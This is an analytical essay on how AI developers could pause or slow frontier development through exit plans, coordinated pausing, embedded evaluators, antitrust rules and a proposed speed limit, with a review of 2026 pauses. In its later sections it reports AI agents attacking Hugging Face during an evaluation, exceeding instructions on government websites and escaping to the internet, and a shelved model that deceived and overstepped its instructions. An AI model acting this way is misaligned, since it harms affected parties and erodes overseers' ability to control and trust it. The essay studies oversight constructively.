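An employee who holds $5 million in shares loses $1 million if a pause cuts the price by a fifth. Before a company lists its shares, employees often can't easily sell them, so most of their wealth depends on the company's next few years. A listing could weaken this incentive to oppose a pause. According to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*, more employees may cash out when the company lists, and people who already have their money have less at risk if they support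 a stop or resign.

Staff can also defeat a board. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within days. Many of them had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. They were also loyal to Altman and angry at a poorly explained decision, so it is hard to know how much the money mattered. At Anthropic, employees will hold a special class of shares with votes on certain matters. If the Trust tried to impose a pause, employees who would lose money from the pause could help the founders resist.

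### Fear of helping rivals

A developer may worry that its rivals could use an announced stopping point to win. If Alder promises to stop once its AI can do most of its researchers' work, Birch can save money and chips for that moment. Birch can also warn customers that Alder's products may soon stop improving.

This worry is reasonable if Birch will race whatever happens. But if Birch might slow down too, Alder could publish its trigger and planned response without revealing how close its models are to the trigger. It could also give the full plan to outside assessors, who would confirm that it exists and report any breach.

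Publishing a stopping point can also create a legal risk. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with Californian and European rules, and California can penalise the company for breaking it. The framework leaves out the promise to stop developing a model that becomes Critical, which remains only in the voluntary Preparedness Framework. Not For Private Gain argues that this casts serious doubt on OpenAI's commitment. A less suspicious explanation is that companies promise as little as they can in any document a government can enforce. Either way, governments that want enforceable exit plans may have to require companies to make the promise to stop as well as keep it.

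### Disagreement about the danger

Senior people at the same company can disagree widely about the risk. Axios reported in September that Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He also said Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Yet Anthropic's filing, in Mowshowitz's view, plays down the danger and treats most alignment problems as ordinary engineering.

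A company can make a plan despite disagreement, as Karnofsky argued in his case for if-then commitments. Problems arise when people wait for the evidence before deciding how they should respond to it.

Suppose one director thinks there is a 2% chance that the next model is dangerous, and another thinks 20%. A test then gives a worrying result, which is five times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is safe. The first director should now think the chance is about 9%, and the second about 56%. If both would stop at anything above 25%, they will disagree about whether to stop, though neither has made a mistake. They could have avoided this by agreeing beforehand that such a result would stop the run for two weeks, whatever each of them then believed.

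### Escalation of commitment

People sometimes put more into a failing project because they chose it themselves, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), the organisational psychologist Barry Staw asked 240 business students to act as a manager with research money to spend. Half chose which of a company's two divisions should get $10 million, and the others learned that a different manager had already chosen. Staw then told some students in each group that the chosen division had since done badly, and told the rest it had done well. Every student then divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

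Students who had made a bad choice themselves gave the same division about $13 million on average. The other three groups gave it about $8 million to $9.5 million. Staw concluded that people were trying to justify their earlier decision.

Later researchers have had mixed results. In *Escalation Bias* (1993), J. Scott Armstrong and two colleagues found little sign of the effect in seven comparisons with 365 people. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (2012), by Sleesman and colleagues, combined many studies and found that personal responsibility increases escalation on average. *Preference-Based Escalation* (2009), by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, offered preference as a different explanation. People usually prefer the option they choose, and they also kept investing in a preferred option when someone else had chosen it. In *Escalation at the Credit Window* (1997), Staw and two colleagues followed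 Californian banks for nine years and found that the banks wrote off more bad loans after a change of senior managers.

These experiments don't explain why AI companies race. The students escalated after bad news, and in Staw's experiment success produced no such effect. Anthropic and OpenAI, however, have had mostly excellent commercial news. The students also faced no rival and had none of their own money at stake. And a company may be right to continue after a setback.

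The research is more relevant when evidence begins to suggest that a company's safety methods don't work. Anthropic's founders chose to build frontier models to make AI safer, so they would be judging whether their own decision had failed. The bank study suggests that someone who didn't make the original choice may find it easier to abandon. That is a reason to let trustees or outside assessors judge whether a company has met its triggers, though the founders will usually know more about the technology.

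### Would a board stop if it believed the danger?

Some people think companies lack exit plans mainly because their leaders don't really believe the danger exists. Suppose Hassabis told Alphabet's board that the next training run would almost certainly kill everyone, and every director believed him. The directors would surely refuse to go ahead, whatever their rivals were doing, because they couldn't benefit from the profits if they died.

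This is convincing when the danger is nearly certain and comes from the company's own model. Real leaders think the danger is much less likely and comes from many companies. Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe has not been enough to make Anthropic stop.

A director also needs a view on what stopping would achieve. Suppose she thinks the chance of catastrophe is 15% if her company continues and 13% if it stops. Across eight billion people, that difference amounts to 160 million expected deaths. If she gave those lives their full weight, she would vote to stop even if that destroyed the company. A director who votes to continue must think that stopping achieves almost nothing, as Kaplan argued for Anthropic, or care a great deal about the company's success. Incentives can influence both judgements, since it is comfortable to conclude that a large sacrifice would be pointless.

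Directors also get most of their information from managers who want to continue. Outside assessors who report directly to the board could help test whether poor information is the main obstacle to a stop. It would be if boards stopped once the assessors warned them of a serious danger. If boards accepted the warning and continued anyway, better information would not be enough.

### Employees who leave

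An employee who thinks the company should stop can always quit. Axios reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that it and OpenAI were both "gambling with our lives" by racing to build self-improving AI. Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed, and said he believed Anthropic was trying its best. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also stayed, though he had warned days earlier that no laboratory could responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

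By early October, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Its head of safety systems had announced his departure days before the attack on Hugging Face.

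In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, dated October 8, Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to resign. Resigning denies a company their skills and the reassurance of employing well-known safety researchers, but it can also make a stop less likely. If four of a company's ten senior researchers would support a pause, and all four leave, their replacements will probably be happy to continue. The company would also lose the staff most likely to notice that it had met a trigger for stopping and to tell the board.

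Employees who leave one at a time give up most of their bargaining power. OpenAI's staff got their chief executive back in 2023 because nearly all of them threatened to leave together, before anyone had left. More than 1,100 AI company employees signed the July letter on pacing, so many already share the concern. A company's leaders would have a strong commercial reason to act on its own trigger if even fifty key researchers promised to resign together over a failure to do so.

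## Slowing down together: agreements, outside checks and law

When one company stops alone, others continue the work, much as they do when one employee resigns. If the leading developers slow down together, none of them loses its place to another.

### What an agreement needs

In the simple game between Alder and Birch, each company gained 1 by racing, whatever the other did. Suppose they agree to stop, and a company that secretly races pays a penalty f if someone catches it, which happens with probability d. Cheating now pays only if

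d × f < 1.

If outsiders have an even chance of noticing a secret training run, the penalty has to be more than twice what the company gains by cheating. No penalty is large enough if nobody can tell whether Birch has stopped. The penalty can be a fine, or Alder can punish Birch by racing again. Without a contract or a law, racing again may be the only punishment available, though it hurts Alder too.

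The companies also need a shared trigger. Suppose Alder will stop when AI can do most of its researchers' work, and Birch will stop when an outside panel finds one of its models dangerous. Alder could reach its trigger and pause alone for months before Birch had to stop.

An agreement also has to include enough of the companies near the frontier. If the leading American developers all stopped for three months, their ranking would stay the same, but the maker of the best open-weight model would roughly catch up with the models they sell. Members can therefore stop for longer without losing their lead if fewer capable companies stay outside the agreement.

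### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of GovAI worked out a scheme of this kind in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Each time a model fails a set of these tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the discovery and pause related work of their own.
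4. Researchers study the capability, and developers put adequate safeguards in place.
5. Developers resume the paused work only once they reach certain safety thresholds.

A model "fails" by showing the dangerous ability. If Alder finds that its new model can run a serious cyberattack without help, Alder stops work on it and tells Birch. Birch then stops similar work, even though none of its own models has failed a test. Under an ordinary if-then commitment, Alder would fall behind by finding the danger first, which would give it a reason not to look very hard. The third step removes much of that reason because Birch stops too.

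It also means that one company's mistake can halt everyone. Suppose four developers each test three models a year, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly failing a harmless model. The chance of at least one needless pause in a year is

1 − 0.95¹² = 46%.

A quick second test by a different team, before rivals have to stop, would prevent most of these. The word "related" could cause more trouble, because Birch will be tempted to argue that its model is a different kind.

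Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ in what makes developers pause. The last column lists the weaknesses most likely to matter now.

| Version | What makes developers pause | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | The public may never hear that a model failed |
| Agreement | Developers promise one another to pause under certain conditions | The promise may break competition law |
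| Shared auditor | One auditor tests several developers' models, and all agree to pause if any model fails | Everyone depends on one auditor's tests and independence |
| Law | The state requires the tests and the pause | Laws take time to pass and bind only developers within their reach |

By late 2026 the industry had part of the third version. METR was assessing both Anthropic and OpenAI, but neither company had promised to pause if METR found a dangerous ability in the other's models.

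### The letter and the September plan

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter doesn't specify what should trigger a slowdown, so people who disagreed about that could all sign it.

Amodei borrowed the phrase for his September essay, which Amodei built around three steps:

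- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer gives outside assessors employee-like access. Anthropic committed to this step alone and asked governments to require it of others.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei says some of this is legally difficult and will need government support.
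- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei thinks calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Current models show many of the relevant failures, so he now believes an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

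ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei ranks the possible agreements within the third step by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Getting rival states to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a modest start that commits neither country to slowing down.

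### What the other leaders endorsed

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of the September essay, which appeared on a Saturday. Their endorsements differed a good deal in substance.

Sam Altman went furthest, agreeing "that we need to pace the frontier" (Brewster (2026), *'Dario is right'*). ABC News reports that he also called embedded evaluators a "great idea", said OpenAI would have them too, and welcomed a federal framework of safety standards. But he did not endorse a stop, and he expects progress to remain rapid, though slower than it could have been, because monitoring and safety arguments take time and money (ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026)). Days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI had also said it would push for compatible international approaches to deciding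 "when and how development should slow or stop", but it did not propose a trigger of its own.

Demis Hassabis also backed the call, consistent with his statement in January that he thought he would favour a pause if every competitor joined. Elon Musk wrote only "Dario is right", which is weak evidence against a prediction, quoted by Scientific American in June, that he "would never slow down". Mark Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown. Meta is behind the leading developers, so they could probably manage a short slowdown without it, but a long one would give Meta time to catch up.

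The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026) noted that nobody knew how far the companies would go in accepting new limits. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). These measures may make a company more careful, but they don't oblige it to slow down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves".

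After Amodei's essay, President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns about AI, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. But his administration was considering whether to give the accord legal force, Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported.

### Letting evaluators in

Amodei calls embedding evaluators inside AI developers the key step for verifying any promise about pacing, and compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would have desks, badges and company laptops. They would check whether a developer follows its own safety rules, and examine both its training process and its finished models.

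Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR had begun work on these terms. The team had six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. It was in early talks with Hugging Face.

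METR publishes its results, but Anthropic can redact non-public information from them. In exchange, METR has the right to disclose that Anthropic made redactions, and whether any finding depends significantly on the redacted material. In November, METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely despite the redactions. So if Anthropic broke a promise to stop training, METR could probably say so publicly, but might not be able to show how it knew.

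On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the assessors are credible partners doing valuable work, but says the agreements don't provide the employee-level access that Altman promised in September. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. The accord requires less than the pledge, because signatories only have to work with external auditors or evaluators of some kind.

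### What evaluators can verify

Evaluators inside a company can check some claims much better than others.

| Claim | How well evaluators could check it |
|---|---|
| No large training run is under way | Fairly well, because a large run occupies thousands of chips for weeks |
| A new model is not yet helping to build the next one | Reasonably well, if the company keeps complete records of internal use |
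| The company has reported every serious incident | Partly, because they can search records and question staff but may miss what nobody recorded |
| Capabilities are advancing no faster than an agreed rate | Poorly |
| The model is safe | Not with any settled method |

METR's own work shows why the agreed rate would be hard to enforce. Even with access to Anthropic's internal data, METR could only narrow the company's progress to between 1.5 and 2.8 times the earlier pace. If the developers had agreed to stay below twice that pace, METR could not have said whether Anthropic was complying. An agreement would be much easier to enforce if it were based on things people can count, such as the chips in a training run or the days a company waits before using a new model.

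Cotra (2026) is worried about the last row. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, she says she thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because companies don't make standard, structured safety claims that someone could check. There is also no accepted way to measure whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. Models do well on some alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught them to pass. Cotra wants companies to publish the evidence so that outsiders can develop standards, which is hard to reconcile with redacting most of it.

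Her argument is a good reason not to rely on evaluators to certify that a model is safe, but it is much less of a problem for a joint pause. Alder needs someone to inspect Birch's chips to know whether Birch has stopped training, and nobody has to settle what alignment means to do that. The evaluators could also tell Alder that Birch has stopped without revealing how advanced Birch's models are, which would fit the kind of visibility Fudenberg and Koh found helpful.

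Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR isn't independent enough to do even this. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would have to refuse the job. METR is also small, and Anthropic can take back the only authority METR has over it, which a bank can't do to its supervisor.

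Revocable access is the most serious of these problems, because a company could withdraw access just when it wanted to break an agreement. But its rivals would notice the evaluators leaving and could treat that as a breach, so even revocable access would give some warning. A law could make the access permanent. Social ties are harder to avoid while so few people understand frontier AI, and the best remedy may be for several evaluators to repeat one another's checks. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

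### The November outline for a law

Amodei's second essay moves from voluntary steps to legislation. Amodei proposes that a law should include at least five things:

- a duty on developers to assess the risks of their models
- tests and audits
- outside evaluators working inside each company
- a speed limit that stops recursive self-improvement from running unchecked
- a controlled pace for frontier development as a whole

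Amodei's outline would also give the government power to block risky training. He treats these principles as a minimum. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that complying with a federal law should not protect a company from being sued for harm it causes through carelessness.

The speed limit is the most original part. After building a much stronger model, a developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to the pressure on AI companies to keep up in the race and satisfy investors.

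The wait limits how often improvements can feed back into research, however good the models become at it. If each model in a chain helps to build the next, but must wait w days before it can help, the chain can gain at most 365/w models a year. That is about 26 with a 14-day wait, six with 60 days and four with 90.

A wait also delays a company less than a pause of the same length, because the older model can keep helping with research. Suppose the new model would make research 1.3 times as fast. Work that takes 90 days with the old model would take 69 days with the new one, so a 90-day wait sets the company back by 21 days. If the new model would double the speed of research, the same wait sets the company back by 45 days. Companies would therefore be most tempted to cheat when self-improvement was fastest, which is also when the wait matters most.

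A developer could try to avoid the rule by never releasing a "much stronger" model. Five successive models, each 10% better than the last, would add up to a 61% gain without triggering the wait. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring each new model to be compared with the last one that completed a wait. They would also have to define "help". Generating training data for the next model clearly counts, but it is less clear whether asking the new model to find a bug in shared software does.

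OpenAI wants a federal framework too. In September its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said the framework should include common testing, incident reporting and shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement, according to ABC News. Shared measures would be particularly useful, because companies can't have a common trigger for slowing down if each measures progress differently.

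Parekh expects the debate to continue into 2027 under a new Congress, with Democrats controlling both houses from January. Their control makes a bill more likely to pass, but Trump could veto it, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each house to override him.

### Why competition law gets in the way

American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It is meant to prevent agreements to produce less or to improve products more slowly. Companies that make such an agreement to protect the public may still break the law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work, and the Supreme Court rejected this as a defence.

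Europe has similar rules. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI developers could reasonably argue that their agreement would make products safer, while the carmakers' agreement made them dirtier. But a company's lawyers would not want to be the first to test that argument.

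The risk depends on what the companies do. This rough guide is for the United States:

| Action | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| One company pauses for its own reasons | Very low |
| Companies publish safety research | Low |
| Companies jointly ask the government for a law | Low, because the law generally protects such requests |
| Companies agree on common safety tests | Moderate, depending on what happens when a model fails |
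| Companies agree when to train or release models | High |

Two companies don't necessarily break antitrust law by pausing at the same time, because a court would want evidence that they agreed to do so. Conditional promises could supply that evidence. If Alder announces that it will delay provided Birch does, and Birch announces the same, a lawyer could describe the first statement as an offer and the second as an acceptance. A shared auditor doesn't fully solve this problem, because courts can find an agreement among competitors who deal only through a go-between.

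The first lawsuit came on September 18, six days after Amodei's essay. Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. The case looks difficult for the subscribers because the leaders endorsed a general idea without fixing a speed or a date, and both Anthropic and OpenAI released stronger models in November. But even a weak case could make companies more cautious about saying anything specific, and a joint slowdown depends on specific terms.

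Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, but Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for one before working on safety. Both can be right, because a shared limit on training is legally very risky but much other useful cooperation is not. The US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about this for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

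Guidance would help with tests and the sharing of safety information. For example, the Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan, but its answer doesn't stop private customers from suing, as the subscribers did. The safest way to limit training is a law that orders every developer to slow down, because the companies then don't need an agreement.

### Stops that governments can order

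The European Union already has a rule that can require a developer to stop. Companies that sign the safety chapter of its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge that its systemic risks, those serious enough to affect society as a whole, are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable or soon will be, the company must reduce them before continuing and, if necessary, restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

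Under the European code, each company writes its own criteria for what is acceptable, much as under the promises that sixteen companies made in Seoul in 2024. The code is stronger than those promises because the EU's AI Act backs it. The Act lets the European Commission fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or about $2.4 billion for a company with Anthropic's revenue of $81 billion a year. The Commission can also require the developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025, but the Act applies to anyone who sells such models in Europe. It has much less power over a model that a company trains in America and uses only internally.

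The United States stopped sales of two leading models in 2026 without a law written for that purpose. On June 10, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted the government to have the power to block dangerous models. Two days later the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models by using export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic restored them on July 1, after 19 days. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

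An executive order that month had called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

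The June order took Anthropic's best products off the market, which no voluntary promise had done. But an order that withdraws one company's models leaves competitors free to win its customers, which puts the company at much the same disadvantage as pausing alone. And because the government has published little about how it judges models, other developers can't easily tell what would trigger another order. A law that applied to every frontier developer and stated its trigger would avoid both problems.

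### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. The suspicion is understandable. Anthropic proposed a possible pause days after it had confidentially filed to go public, and Scientific American reported in June that sceptics saw business strategy in the proposal.

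Some of Amodei's rules could protect large companies from smaller competitors. If risk assessments and evaluators cost a developer $20 million a year, that would be about 0.02% of Anthropic's revenue but a fifth of the revenue of a start-up that earns $100 million. Lawmakers could largely avoid this by applying the rules only to the companies that spend the most on training.

The speed limit, by contrast, delays a company that has just built a much stronger model. If lawmakers defined "stronger" by comparison with the best models on the market, rivals that were behind could catch up during the wait. Amodei also declines to ask for protection from lawsuits or from stricter state laws, which counts against Sacks's argument because an established company would benefit from both. Amodei's plan could still help Anthropic in other ways, and a government would be unwise to let any one developer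 write the details.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but doesn't think the industry should police itself, especially at the suggestion of a company that he says is winning. This is a strong objection to voluntary evaluators and the White House accord, but a much weaker one to a law under which a public body decides when a company may proceed.

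### Would China gain ground?

Amodei responds to the fear of China by arguing that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up relatively little strategic advantage. The loss depends on how much each new model speeds up research. On the earlier figures, a company that built two much stronger models a year would lose 42 days if each made research 1.3 times as fast, and 90 days if each doubled its speed. The best open-weight model was 93 days behind. American developers could therefore accept the wait for a year and keep about half of that lead in the first case, but they would lose nearly all of it in the second.

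Amodei would protect the lead by maintaining export controls on advanced chips, and he supports three bills to that end. Parekh reports that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has disagreed with Amodei all year about China and open-source AI. The controls may give American companies time to slow down. They could also make it harder to persuade China to slow down, since China would be accepting a limit while the United States withheld the chips it needed to catch up. Amodei compares his proposal to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side able to deter the other. Verification would be harder than this comparison suggests, because inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can check how a company is using an AI model.

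A lead over China also doesn't protect Americans from an American model that its developer can't control. Officials who treat any slowdown as a benefit to China aren't accounting for that danger.

### Does the plan ask too little?

Mowshowitz supports the export controls and agrees with Amodei about lawsuits and state laws. He still objects mainly to Amodei's assumption that careful work can make the risks very small. He grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But if they would not work on a superintelligent system, waiting 60 to 90 days between models would only delay disaster by a few months at a time.

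A campaign called Team Human, launched in the autumn, demands an international agreement to slow AI down. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* argues that Anthropic has understated both the risks of self-improving AI and the barriers to controlling it.

The best reply is that a stricter agreement would need the same evaluators, usage records and legal power to block training. A government that can't tell whether a company has waited 90 days can't enforce a ban on training either. But these tools aren't enough on their own. Amodei opposes a general pause, so his plan doesn't include a trigger for one. If the evaluators found in 2027 that nobody's safeguards worked, governments would still have to decide what to do, and in a hurry. They could agree now on which findings would stop the largest training runs at every company, even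 if they hoped never to use the agreement.

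## What stops during a pause, how the time is used and how work resumes

An order to stop the largest training runs would leave a developer free to improve its existing models, use them for research and sell them. Each of these activities has its own dangers, so two companies can both say they have paused while running very different risks.

### Five activities a pause can cover

| If the developer stops | It removes | It leaves |
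|---|---|---|
| Large pretraining runs | The danger from a more capable model that doesn't exist yet | Every danger from existing models, which further training can make more capable |
| Further training of existing models | New abilities and bad habits from that training, and attacks by agents during it | The models as they already are |
| Internal use for AI research | The model's help in building its successor, and its chances to sabotage that work | Research that staff do with older models |
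| Public release | Misuse of the new model by customers | Accidents inside the company, and faster research if staff keep using the model |
| Service to existing customers | Misuse of models the company already sells | Similar models from rivals, and any copies people have already downloaded |

Even if a company makes all of these stops, a thief could still copy the weights of a model it has already trained and run the model without the company's safeguards. Only better security or deleting the weights would help. The best time to improve security is therefore before training, when there are no weights to steal.

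A pause that stops only pretraining may do little to hold back capabilities. Developers can also make an existing model considerably more capable through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for its successes.

Deciding whether to pause tests is harder. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, so a pause that lets every test continue leaves that danger in place. But a developer that stops all testing can't find out whether its repairs work. OpenAI compromised in August by keeping its largest planned run on hold and using smaller training jobs and evaluations to test its safeguards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

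Researchers can also go on having ideas while a run waits. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, algorithms become three times as efficient. If that continued through a six-week delay, the later run would get

3^(6/52) ≈ 1.14

times as much out of each chip. At double the normal pace of overall progress, with algorithms supplying all the extra, the gain would be about 46%. A developer that wants a delay to slow capabilities therefore has to move researchers to other work as well.

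### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work in 2026. In every case below, the company made the decision itself.

| Company | What stopped | Reason given | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for deployment | The Hugging Face attack, and early signs that Astra might be "Critical" for cybersecurity | Two weeks; the largest planned run waited until August 28 |
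| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | A research model got limited access to the internet | Until October 1, probably 11 days |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests | For good, though a successor came out in November |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | A higher standard of security and alignment | At least six weeks |
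| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | Filters against misuse need to improve | Until they do |
| Anthropic, from November | Use of each new frontier model to make later ones more capable | A first step towards a speed limit | 14 days after training |

OpenAI announced its August pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Liu (2026) reported in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that some of the work had already resumed by then. Altman said that OpenAI still expected to launch a new model soon and that the pause would affect later releases. In *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs*, Harrison Dupré (2026) quotes Mia Glaese, a safety lead at the company, as saying that it was "very far from everything running back to normal".

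Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described the delay as perhaps the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically over cybersecurity. Developers had held models back before for other reasons. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2 because it feared misuse, and released it nine months later. Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but didn't release it until March 2023. Waiting did not prevent a chatbot boom, which OpenAI started with ChatGPT in the meantime.

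Accounts differ on when and why OpenAI paused training in September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI decided to pause on September 25, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites during the summer. A month later, OpenAI gave a different cause, saying that one of its research models had used a configuration error to reach the internet, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports an 11-day suspension, which puts the start at September 20, five days before the public heard of it.

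This pause covered more than the August one because OpenAI also stopped using its most capable models internally, KSL reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Releases continued, with OpenAI launching two other GPT-6 models at about the same time, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

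Rivals learned of the August pause and Anthropic's delay only after each had begun. A developer that hopes others will stop too should announce its pause at the start, while they can still join.

### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On September 28 it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had done badly in alignment tests. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions to complete a task. These faults are worse together because a model that exceeds its instructions and then hides it is hard to catch.

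Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but objects that a private company should not make it alone. A developer that had judged the same results less strictly could have released the model. Withholding the new model also did nothing about OpenAI's existing products, which Jackson points out were risky. On the same day, the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, already on sale, had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models.

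OpenAI said it would build later GPT-6 versions from the same base model and work on the failings that had stopped this one. That is reasonable if the fault came from the later stages of training, but it also means OpenAI kept the base model when it shelved the product. Someone could still steal that model, and OpenAI's own staff could still make mistakes with it.

### Anthropic's delay

When Amodei announced Anthropic's six-week delay, he said the company had decided to require a higher standard for its next generation of models than it had yet reached (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Because the delay came before pretraining, Anthropic could improve its security before there was a new model to steal.

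Parekh says Anthropic had also already moved dozens of technical staff from the teams that make models more capable to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving over 100 more, including several of its most senior capability leads. It set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and it found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, with its models doing much of the searching. Amodei calls these steps experiments, so Anthropic has not promised to repeat them.

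One of StanislavKrym's readers asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and been about to spend a few weeks on the later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a false claim this public. The staff moves are better evidence that the delay was real, because an ordinary gap between runs wouldn't require Anthropic to take people off capability work. Anthropic could settle the question by showing its evaluators the schedule it had before it decided to wait.

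### What the delays cost

The day before its developer conference, OpenAI gave up the release of a model that Gangwar says was expected to be much better at working without human help. Jackson reports that some users promised to switch to Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. OpenAI was also growing more slowly than Anthropic. Liu puts second-quarter revenue at $6.7 billion for OpenAI and more than $11.5 billion for Anthropic. But GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale in mid-November, so OpenAI's customers waited only about two to seven weeks for a better model.

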